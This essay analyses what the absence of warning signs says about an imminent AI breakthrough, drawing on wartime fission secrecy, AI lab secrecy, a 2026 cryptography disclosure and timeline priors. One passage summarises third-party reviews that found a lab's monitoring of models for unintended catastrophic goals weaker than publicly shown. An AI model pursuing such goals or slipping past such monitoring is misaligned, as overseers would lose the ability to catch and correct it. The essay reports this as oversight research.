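In the table, even the team has only a 70% chance of detecting an imminent breakthrough, because people close to a discovery often don't know they are close, as Szilard didn't in December 1938. For the general public, the detection probability equals the false-alarm rate, so silence is not evidence either way.

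### How physicists hid fission research

In 1935, Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous nuclear results only with colleagues in a few countries. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Szilard tried to do this after the discovery of fission. In the spring of 1939, he and three other émigré physicists asked laboratories in America, Britain and France to delay papers on the neutrons that fission releases. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. The group doubted that everyone would comply and feared it would struggle to raise money for nuclear power if others published first. In April it published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

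Physicists in America imposed secrecy on themselves a year later. In February 1940, Szilard held back his own paper, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish how few neutrons carbon absorbs, but he eventually complied. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb. Two Berkeley physicists then published the first step of that route in the Physical Review of 15 June, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission.

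That slip helped settle the argument. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had proposed a censorship committee in April, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project. Within weeks of the June paper, journal editors were sending him fission papers, and his committee was deciding which ones they could print.

The ban hid the results well. German physicists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and switched to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. The neutron results of 1939 were public, but the 1940 discoveries that made a bomb look practical stayed secret.

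### What Flerov inferred from the missing papers

The ban was much worse at hiding that the Americans had a secret. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves. While serving in the air force during the war, he looked for new work on uranium and noticed that foreign papers, once regular, had disappeared, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. Linda Hall Library puts the gap at two years, which fits an American ban that began in mid-1940. Flerov concluded that other countries were secretly building an atomic bomb, and in 1941 and 1942 he warned colleagues and officials, including Stalin, by letter. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a claim that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery also helped convince the Soviets.

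Flerov and Earl Warren both took quiet as a sign of hidden activity. But Flerov knew that a steady flow of papers had stopped. Without a secret programme, physicists would probably have kept publishing, so the quiet was more likely if a programme existed. Warren had no earlier run of sabotage to compare with California's quiet winter.

Chance can't explain the gap. If papers had been appearing at an average of one a month, the odds against two empty years would be about 26 billion to one. The serious alternative to a secret programme is that the war had moved physicists to other work, such as radar, or had kept journals from reaching Flerov. Suppose he initially thought there was a 30% chance of a secret programme, and that such a gap had a 90% chance of appearing if there was one and a 30% chance if there wasn't. The gap should have raised his estimate to about 56%. If he could have ruled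 out enough innocent explanations to cut the chance of a gap without a programme to 3%, his estimate should have risen to about 93%.

Some of the evidence supported those innocent explanations. TIME reported that there was so little new, non-secret research that the Physical Review had gone from two issues a month to one, so the decline in publishing extended beyond fission. But the article also said that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of research, so its readers had less need than Flerov to infer secrecy from missing papers.

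Flerov couldn't tell from the missing papers how far anyone had got. He suspected Germany as well as America and Britain, and Germany did have a project. But when he and his colleagues studied it in Germany after the war, they found that it hadn't advanced very far, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*.

Flerov's letters may also get more credit than they deserve. According to the museum's profile, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the one addressed to him. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American efforts shortly after June 1941. By the time the Soviet government resumed its uranium research in September 1942, it had learned of the Western work through at least two routes.

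### What AI laboratories no longer publish

To repeat Flerov's inference for AI, an observer would need a subject on which a laboratory had published regularly and then stopped, while its papers on other subjects continued. AI laboratories' silence is mostly too broad to support that inference. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, design and training method. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and quoted a researcher there who couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Laboratories have commercial reasons to withhold research whether or not they are close to a breakthrough, so a general lack of papers should hardly change a forecast in either direction.

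Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is an extreme case. By late 2025, it had raised about $3 billion and released no product. That November, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how people manage to learn so well from so little. Sutskever said he had opinions, but that this was one of the ideas people in the field no longer discuss freely. He might have given that answer whether the company had a nearly finished method or only an untested hunch. Flerov could compare the years with few publications to the earlier years with many, but Safe Superintelligence has no earlier period of frequent publication to compare against.

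Outsiders also can't test the strongest models, because companies use them internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on its coverage of unreleased models. The company lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment.

Two METR reviews of that report show how much the unpublished evidence can matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals nobody intended. They worked from the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought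 the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions didn't change.

For a second review, Anthropic gave METR much more of its private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Crossing it would be the kind of general sign that, on Christiano's view, people should watch for. The public read about this possibility on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

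Both times, a closer look made the evidence more worrying. Two cases are very few, but if closer looks usually have this effect, people who read only the public reports should allow for it in advance.

Seeing no warning signs is much weaker evidence against an imminent breakthrough if outsiders learn of them about four months late. In the earlier example of a precursor that appears six months before X, seeing nothing lowered a 5% forecast to 2.7% for an observer certain to notice the precursor at once. If it appears inside a laboratory, only an insider could notice it that quickly. An outsider who hears four months late would have a one-in-six chance of knowing about it by today, so seeing nothing lowers her forecast only to 4.4%. If she relied on papers that the laboratory held back for six months, the precursor and X would become public at the same time.

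### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

Rumours of an AI breakthrough in code-breaking spread in late November 2026. Elon Musk posted that he had heard from a few people that an AI laboratory could break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of the internet (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*). On 30 November, Nadim Kobeissi, who created an encrypted chat app, wrote that he had seen an unreleased Anthropic paper with a major result (Raw Story, 2026, *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper*).

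That day Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The papers were not about RSA. In *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, Tangermann (2026) called the announcement "far less pressing" than the rumour.

On Wednesday 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, new standards that should withstand quantum computers. On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected systems,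 and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

A careful outsider could have worked out a fair amount between the Wednesday and the Saturday. The NSA's advice was weak evidence by itself, because these networks already faced a 1 January deadline, as Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Suppose she put the chance of a hidden discovery at 5%, and the chance of such advice coming that week at 80% if there was a discovery and 40% if there wasn't. The advice would have raised her estimate to only about 9.5%.

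But officials also gave a reason: AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use (Hale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). That removed most of the doubt about whether a discovery existed. A joint statement by three federal bodies the same day specified that the companies were American, and only a few American companies had strong enough models.

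She could also have ruled out the most obvious guess, that the officials meant Monday's lattice papers. The main post-quantum standards are based on lattices, so the NSA would hardly have told people to switch to them quickly if lattices were the problem. The discoveries more likely concerned the older encryption that the new standards replace. On Saturday the companies confirmed that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

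Outsiders couldn't have known how serious the encryption flaws were. The NSA called them "a significant threat", while the three-agency statement described no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months", so outsiders can't calculate how long the companies kept them secret.

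On Monday night it was reasonable to dismiss the rumour about RSA, because the lattice papers seemed to explain what people had heard. But laboratories had found weaknesses in encryption that people use every day. The Financial Times later reported that these findings don't break RSA-2048, so the rumour was wrong on that detail. Whether or not it came from those findings, it was a mistake to take the lattice papers as proof that there was nothing else to find.

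The reason for secrecy in this case was unusually strong, because publishing the methods would help attackers. A laboratory with a new way to train models would mainly want to keep it from competitors and might not tell the government about it.

### Traces that are hard to hide

Even these discoveries didn't stay completely hidden. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists clues that came before the announcements, including vague posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. Any large project also has to hire people and buy chips, and some of its staff will leave for rivals.

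Companies also have good reasons to announce a success. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% on the Monday of the RSA rumour. Joliot's group had a similar motive in 1939, when it needed money for nuclear power. Szilard understood how much researchers lose by keeping their work secret, and he suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing.

A secret is much more likely to leak when many people know it. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it each month. Over six months, a project of 300 people has about an 83% chance of at least one leak, while a team of five has about a 3% chance.

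Traces like these show that a project exists better than they show how well it is going. In 2025, anyone could read that Google would supply chips to Safe Superintelligence and that one of the startup's founders had left for Meta, but neither fact revealed whether its research was working. People can also draw the right conclusion from a trace that doesn't support it. In January 1939, by Szilard's account, a secretary at Columbia University mistakenly opened a telegram saying that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard correctly concluded that Joliot was working on fission. But Weart found that Joliot hadn't begun his fission experiments when the physicist the telegram was meant for left Paris, and it isn't clear what the message was about.

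A small team with a cheap new idea, as in Byrnes's scenario, would leave few of these traces:

| Trace | Large project | Five people with a cheap idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | Large enough to make the news | None, if ordinary graphics cards are enough |
| Hiring | Many openings in one specialty | One or two people, often friends |
| Staff moves | Several at once, which rivals notice | One resignation, which looks ordinary |
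| Leaks | Likely within months | Unlikely |
| Papers that stop | A whole group goes quiet | A few authors go quiet |
| Announcement | Soon after success, to impress investors | Soon after success, to raise money |

Published papers probably give outsiders the best chance of noticing such a team. If its members had published regularly on one subject and then stopped, a specialist who knew their work might repeat Flerov's inference. But researchers also stop publishing when they change jobs or give up on an idea, and a team of newcomers would have no earlier papers, so no one would notice that it wasn't publishing.

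The absence of visible signs is mostly evidence against a breakthrough by a large project. Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 5% chance of arriving within a year, split equally between large projects and small teams. She would notice signs of a large project's breakthrough 80% of the time and of a small team's 10% of the time, and she would see false signs 5% of the time when no breakthrough was coming. If she sees no signs, her forecast falls to about 3%, and the small teams' share of it rises from half to about 82%.

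### What disclosure laws would change

Three major proposals to regulate advanced AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would do the most to raise the government's chance of detecting a coming breakthrough, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might see an internal model, or hear about a promising experiment, long before any release. However, most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials would learn less about models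 that a company keeps for its own use. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also provide for evaluations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Giving the government more access wouldn't necessarily help anyone else. In December the government knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did, and it helped decide what the public would hear. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't rest on judgements that outsiders can't check. She notes that companies don't yet make structured, verifiable claims about risk.

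If publishing evaluators' findings raised other researchers' chance of detecting an imminent breakthrough from 20% to 60%, a year without signs would lower their forecast of one from 5% to 2.2%, instead of to 4.2%. Almost all of the improvement in detection would be at the large companies that the bills target. A group of five people with a few graphics cards would probably never be evaluated.

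## What silence should do to a forecast and to a plan

A small team with an idea that takes few resources to develop might show outsiders no warning signs. A forecaster who worries about such a team has to assume how often people come up with such ideas, and how a year without warning signs changes her forecast depends heavily on that assumption.

The simplest assumption is that a breakthrough is like rolling a 1 on a 20-sided die, where the expected wait is always 20 more rolls. Scott Garrabrant proposed the die in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay. The *Our Team* page of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, lists him as a mathematician there. Garrabrant noted that he can predict his estimate of the wait will be wrong just before he rolls the 1, but can't avoid the error. He saw nothing wrong with that.

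Another reader objected that a 1 is more likely than not to turn up within 14 rolls. That is also true, since the chance is 51%. The average wait is 20 rolls because a few very long runs raise it.

### One missing idea

The die has a constant hazard rate. If an idea arrives at a constant rate of h a year, then

chance that it arrives within t years = 1 − e^(−ht)

where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance within one year is 9.5%, and it's still 9.5% after any number of years without success.

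Under this assumption, nothing builds up before the idea arrives, so the year before it looks like any other year. Seeing no signs is therefore equally probable whether or not the idea is imminent. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the silence should not change the forecast.

However, the constant rate applies only to when somebody has the idea. Turning an idea into a working system takes time, as it did with nuclear fission, and people may notice the work. If the work takes a year and is easy to see, a forecaster who sees none of it has good evidence that the system won't arrive in the next few months, even though the idea might come tomorrow.

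### Several ideas in sequence

Suppose instead that a breakthrough needs several ideas, and researchers can't find one until they have the ones before it. If each arrives at the same constant rate, the total wait follows an Erlang distribution, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic. With k ideas missing,

chance of finishing within t years = 1 − e^(−ht) × [1 + ht + (ht)²/2 + … + (ht)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

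The sum in brackets has k terms, one for each number of ideas from none to k − 1 that researchers might have found by then. At a rate of 0.1 a year for each idea, the results are:

| Ideas missing | Within one year | Within ten years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.47% | 26% | 20 years |
| 3 | 0.015% | 8% | 30 years |

If three ideas are missing instead of one, the average wait is three times as long, but success within a year is about 600 times less likely. This is the best argument for inferring from missing ideas that a breakthrough isn't imminent, but it applies only if we know that several are missing.

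Forecasters usually don't know how many ideas are missing. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen suggests starting with a mixture of Erlang distributions of different shapes, then adjusting it for how many people will be doing original AI research. To make the mixture, a forecaster works out the chance of a breakthrough for each possible number of missing ideas, then averages the results, weighted by how likely she thinks each number is.

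For example, she might think there is a 20% chance that one idea is missing, a 30% chance that two are, and a 50% chance that three are. Her chance of success within a year is then about 2%, and 93% of that comes from the possibility that only one idea is missing. If she instead averaged the number of missing ideas first and rounded the result from 2.3 to two, she would get 0.47%, which is less than a quarter of the right answer.

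The adjustment for research effort can matter even more. If AI made research ten times as fast, the chances in the table's ten-year column would apply to a single year. The chance of finding one missing idea within a year would rise about sevenfold, from 9.5% to 63%, and the chance of finding three would rise about 500-fold, from 0.015% to 8%. So anyone who relies on a long list of missing ideas should watch the speed of research closely.

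### Ideas that nobody outside has noticed

This assumes that the forecaster knows which ideas researchers have already found. Suppose three ideas were missing ten years ago and the breakthrough hasn't happened. If she would have noticed each discovery and has noticed none, all three are still missing, and the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year is still 0.015%.

If she can't see the ideas at all, she has to allow for progress she missed. There is a 40% chance that three ideas are still missing, a 40% chance that two are, and a 20% chance that only one is. Her forecast for the coming year is therefore 2.1%, about 135 times as high as ten years earlier. If she had a 50% chance of noticing each idea and has noticed none, her forecast is 0.9%.

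A breakthrough can therefore be more likely at the end of a long quiet period than at the start. For an observer who notices half of the ideas, the estimate rises from 0.015% to 0.9% over ten years because researchers have had that time to work. Seeing no ideas lowers the estimate, which would otherwise be 2.1%.

### What years of failure teach

A forecaster may also not know the rate at which ideas arrive. Each year without success is then some evidence that the rate is low. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for cases like this. If the forecaster starts by treating every chance of success per trial, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, then after n trials without a success, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

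*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to AGI. It counted each year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, as one failed trial. The 64 failures by the start of 2020 gave a chance of 1/66, or 1.5%, for the next year and about 20% by the end of 2036. After so many failures, seven more lower the chance for the next year only to 1/73, or 1.4%.

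Davidson thought the calculation had severe problems. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so somebody using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. The answer for the early years also depends on the length of a trial, as a commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out. The rule gives a 99.7% chance of success by the end of the first year if each trial lasts a day, but a 50% chance over the first 30 years if each trial lasts 30 years.

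Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a more reasonable figure for the first year, which he based on how long other ambitious technologies had taken. He favoured something between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that his method still treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year is 1/F, then after n failures it is

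1/(n + F)

in the simplest version, and Laplace's rule is the case where F is 2. With F at 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 comes to 4%.

Without the 64 years of failure, the same assumptions would have given a 5% chance over a period of that length, so the failure lowered the forecast by only about a fifth. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far isn't strong evidence against AGI by 2036. In his framework, anyone who forecast less than about 5% must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

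Davidson argues that the trials in his method don't have to be real events, because the method needs only a sensible spread of probability over how much total effort AGI will take. One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* on LessWrong called the first-trial probability useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" at AGI was. This is a reasonable complaint about the wording. The first-trial probability, which describes the spread, is still very uncertain. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, which also counted researchers and computing power as measures of effort, was 8%, but he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

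Davidson deliberately ignored evidence about how close researchers were, so his figures aren't forecasts for someone who has seen the general signs of 2026. They are useful for showing the effect of failure alone. The table compares how ten more years of failure would change the chance of success in the following year under each assumption.

| Assumption | Chance now | Chance after ten more years |
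|---|---|---|
| One idea missing, known rate of 0.1 a year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Unknown rate, Laplace's rule after 71 failures | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Three ideas missing, all progress visible, none seen | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| Three ideas missing, all progress hidden | 0.015% | 2.1% |

### Why ten quiet months aren't ten pieces of evidence

An observer may check for signs every month and, each time she finds none, feel surer that X isn't coming. Suppose she gives X a 5% chance of arriving next December, and her chance of seeing nothing in any given month is 60% if it is coming and 95% if it isn't. One quiet month lowers her forecast to 3.2%, as in the first worked example. If the months were independent, ten of them would lower it to about 0.05%.

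The months are probably far from independent. Suppose the 60% figure came from not knowing whether she could see this kind of breakthrough coming, and there is a 50% chance that she has a blind spot, for instance because she has never heard of the team. If X were coming, she would see nothing in 95% of months if she had the blind spot and in 25% if she didn't, so the average for one month is still 60%.

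Ten quiet months now lower her forecast only to 2.6%. The early months nearly rule out the possibility that X is coming where she can see it. Later months add almost nothing, and another quiet year would leave her forecast at 2.6%, because a breakthrough in her blind spot would look the same to her as no breakthrough.

To lower the forecast further, she needs an observer with a different blind spot. If a friend inside a rival laboratory has an independent 50% chance of being unable to see X and has also had ten quiet months, the forecast falls to 1.3%. A hundred commentators who all read the same papers would add very little evidence.

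### False alarms

In late 2026, a person who follows AI closely seldom goes a month without encountering rumours or ambiguous results. These are common whether or not a particular breakthrough is near, and their effect on the argument from silence depends on how they occur.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an imminent breakthrough at 5%, and would see something alarming in 70% of the years just before one. If she would also see something alarming in 5% of other years, a quiet year lowers her forecast to 1.6%. If she would see false alarms in half of other years, a quiet year lowers it only to 3.1%. Frequent false alarms make quiet years less common when no breakthrough is coming, so a quiet year is weaker evidence against one.

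The result is different if false alarms are just as common before a real breakthrough as at other times. Suppose she has a 70% chance of seeing a real sign if a breakthrough is imminent, and a separate 50% chance of a false alarm in every year. Complete silence would still lower her forecast to 1.6%, but she would get it in only about half of years. An alarming event would raise her forecast only to 8%, compared with 43% if false alarms occurred in 5% of years.

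People respond to false alarms by ignoring anything that resembles one, as Archdeacon did with reports of the Wrights' flights. Someone who dismisses every rumour would call almost any year quiet, so her reports of quiet years should hardly change the forecast.

### When it is safe to wait

A low probability of an imminent breakthrough doesn't by itself show that preparation can wait. Yudkowsky's essay borrows an example from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. If astronomers spotted a spaceship and knew that aliens would land in 30 years, people would start thinking about the landing today. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who proposed waiting should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to start each part.

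Russell's example shows that "30 years" is an incomplete reason to wait. If preparing for the aliens takes 20 years, there are ten years to spare, but if it takes 40, people are already late. The example doesn't show how to act on a 5% chance, because its date is certain.

Nobody knows when an AI breakthrough will arrive, and a plan to act when signs appear works only if the warning time is longer than the response time. The warning time runs from when the person planning learns of a sign to when the breakthrough arrives. The response time includes persuading other people that the sign is real as well as doing the work. It can be long. For example, most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start.

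Here is one possible set of warning times for a breakthrough:

| Warning time | Chance | Six-month response | 18-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Too late | Too late |
| 3 months | 20% | Too late | Too late |
| 9 months | 20% | In time | Too late |
| 3 years | 20% | In time | In time |
| 10 years | 10% | In time | In time |

Someone who waits for a sign before starting a six-month response would finish in time in 50% of cases, or in 30% if the response takes 18 months. Even a response that took no time would fail in the 30% of cases that come with no warning.

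Those figures apply before she has looked for signs. Suppose she gives X a 5% chance of arriving exactly a year from now, looks today and sees nothing. Ignoring false alarms, her forecast falls to 3.6%. But she can also rule out a warning of three or ten years, because she would have seen a sign by now. If X is still coming, she will get nine months' warning at most. A six-month response that begins at the first sign would now be in time in only 29% of the cases where X arrives.

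She can also work out the chance that X arrives with too short a warning for her. Before she looked, this was 5% × 50%, or 2.5%. After she looks and sees nothing, it's still 2.5%, because the silence lowered her forecast only by removing cases in which she would have had plenty of time.

The absence of warning signs can be evidence about whether an AI breakthrough is coming and still be a poor reason to delay preparation. People who plan to act on the first sign have the least reason to take comfort from its absence, though they are the most likely to do so.

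Whether to prepare now also depends on cost. If the chance of being caught unprepared is 2.5%, and preparing in time would prevent all the harm, then preparing now is worthwhile on average only if the harm would be at least about 40 times the cost of preparing. Cheap precautions against a disaster would easily pass that test, but waiting would be better if the precaution were very expensive and the loss moderate.

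She can also try to respond faster. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people leave when a fire alarm rings partly because schools have drilled them since childhood, and suggested that a group could choose an advance in AI beforehand and practise changing its behaviour when the advance occurs. Another reader suggested asking anyone who names such a signal how much warning it would give. If planning and practice cut her response time from six months to two, her chance of getting caught out would fall from 2.5% to 1.5%, even if her forecast didn't improve.

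When people hesitate to act because they don't know when AGI will arrive, part of their doubt may really be about whether other people will agree with them. Yudkowsky proposes a test for someone who hesitates because AGI has only a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years. She should imagine that everyone agreed on that figure and on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, her hesitation had little to do with the date.

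### The cost of starting too early

Preparing for a breakthrough that doesn't come also has downsides, which people who emphasise the danger of waiting often pass over. Suppose preparation goes stale after a year and X has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. Someone who prepares every year will have prepared 20 times on average by the time X arrives, and all but the last will look wasted, even if every one was a good decision. After several of these, she may run out of money, or other people may stop listening to her.

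Early work may also prepare for the wrong thing. A safety method for a kind of AI that researchers abandon five years later might be of little use. This is the strongest reason to delay some kinds of work, but it applies less to work that would help with many possible systems.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks people who try to reduce the risk from AI already put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. He thinks this happens because each funder supports the few projects at the top of its list, and the lists are similar. A project that would help in 30 years but not in ten may then get no money, even if everyone's forecast is correct. People also stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding.

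*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. On those figures, a project that will be ready in 2027 has a 75% chance of beating AGI, and one that will be ready in 2034 has a 50% chance. If the two would be equally useful, the faster one is better. But if funders have already paid for 20 fast projects, and the next would add only a tenth as much as the first slow one, the slow project has more than six times the expected value.

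This example supports the general policy discussed in *Broad timelines*, which is to treat a wide range of dates as plausible and base decisions on the whole range. Someone following it would do some work that produces results quickly and some that takes decades. A quiet year might shift the balance slightly towards the slower work, but would rarely justify dropping the faster work.

Yudkowsky worries more about people who never start. He recalls that in MIRI's early days, people who donated one year tended to donate the next, while those who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later. He advises anyone who intends to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing and publishing the best plan they can think of. This takes so little time that even someone who expects AGI in 50 years has no good reason to refuse.

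### What a quiet year supports

If an observer chose her signs in advance, had a fair chance of seeing them, and saw none, she can lower her forecast that X will arrive this year, especially if X would need a large project. The same silence doesn't show that X is decades away. AGI might not need X, so a lower forecast for X doesn't automatically mean a lower one for AGI.

The opposite mistake is to think that a breakthrough must be close because none has happened for so long. Gamblers make this mistake at roulette. According to *Monte Carlo Fallacy*, the ball at the Monte Carlo Casino landed on black 26 times in a row on 18 August 1913. On a fair wheel with one zero, the chance of such a run is about one in 137 million. But after the 26th black, the chance of red on the next spin was still 18 in 37.

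A run of failures can sometimes make success more likely. *Gamblers Verity*, an essay on Gwern.net, describes a world where someone fixes 100 coin flips in advance by shuffling 50 heads and 50 tails. After ten heads in a row, 40 heads and 50 tails remain, so the chance that the next flip is tails has risen to 56%. The same reasoning applies to a search through a finite list that definitely contains the answer. If Szilard had known that exactly one of the 92 elements would sustain a chain reaction, and had tested them in random order, his chance of success on the next test would have risen from 1 in 92 to 1 in 10 after 82 failures.

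Szilard didn't know whether any element would work. If he had thought there was a 50% chance that one would, then 82 failures would have raised the chance of success on the next test only from 0.5% to 1%, and lowered the chance that any element worked from 50% to about 10%. People looking for a new way to build AI know even less, because nobody can list all the candidates or say how many they have ruled out.
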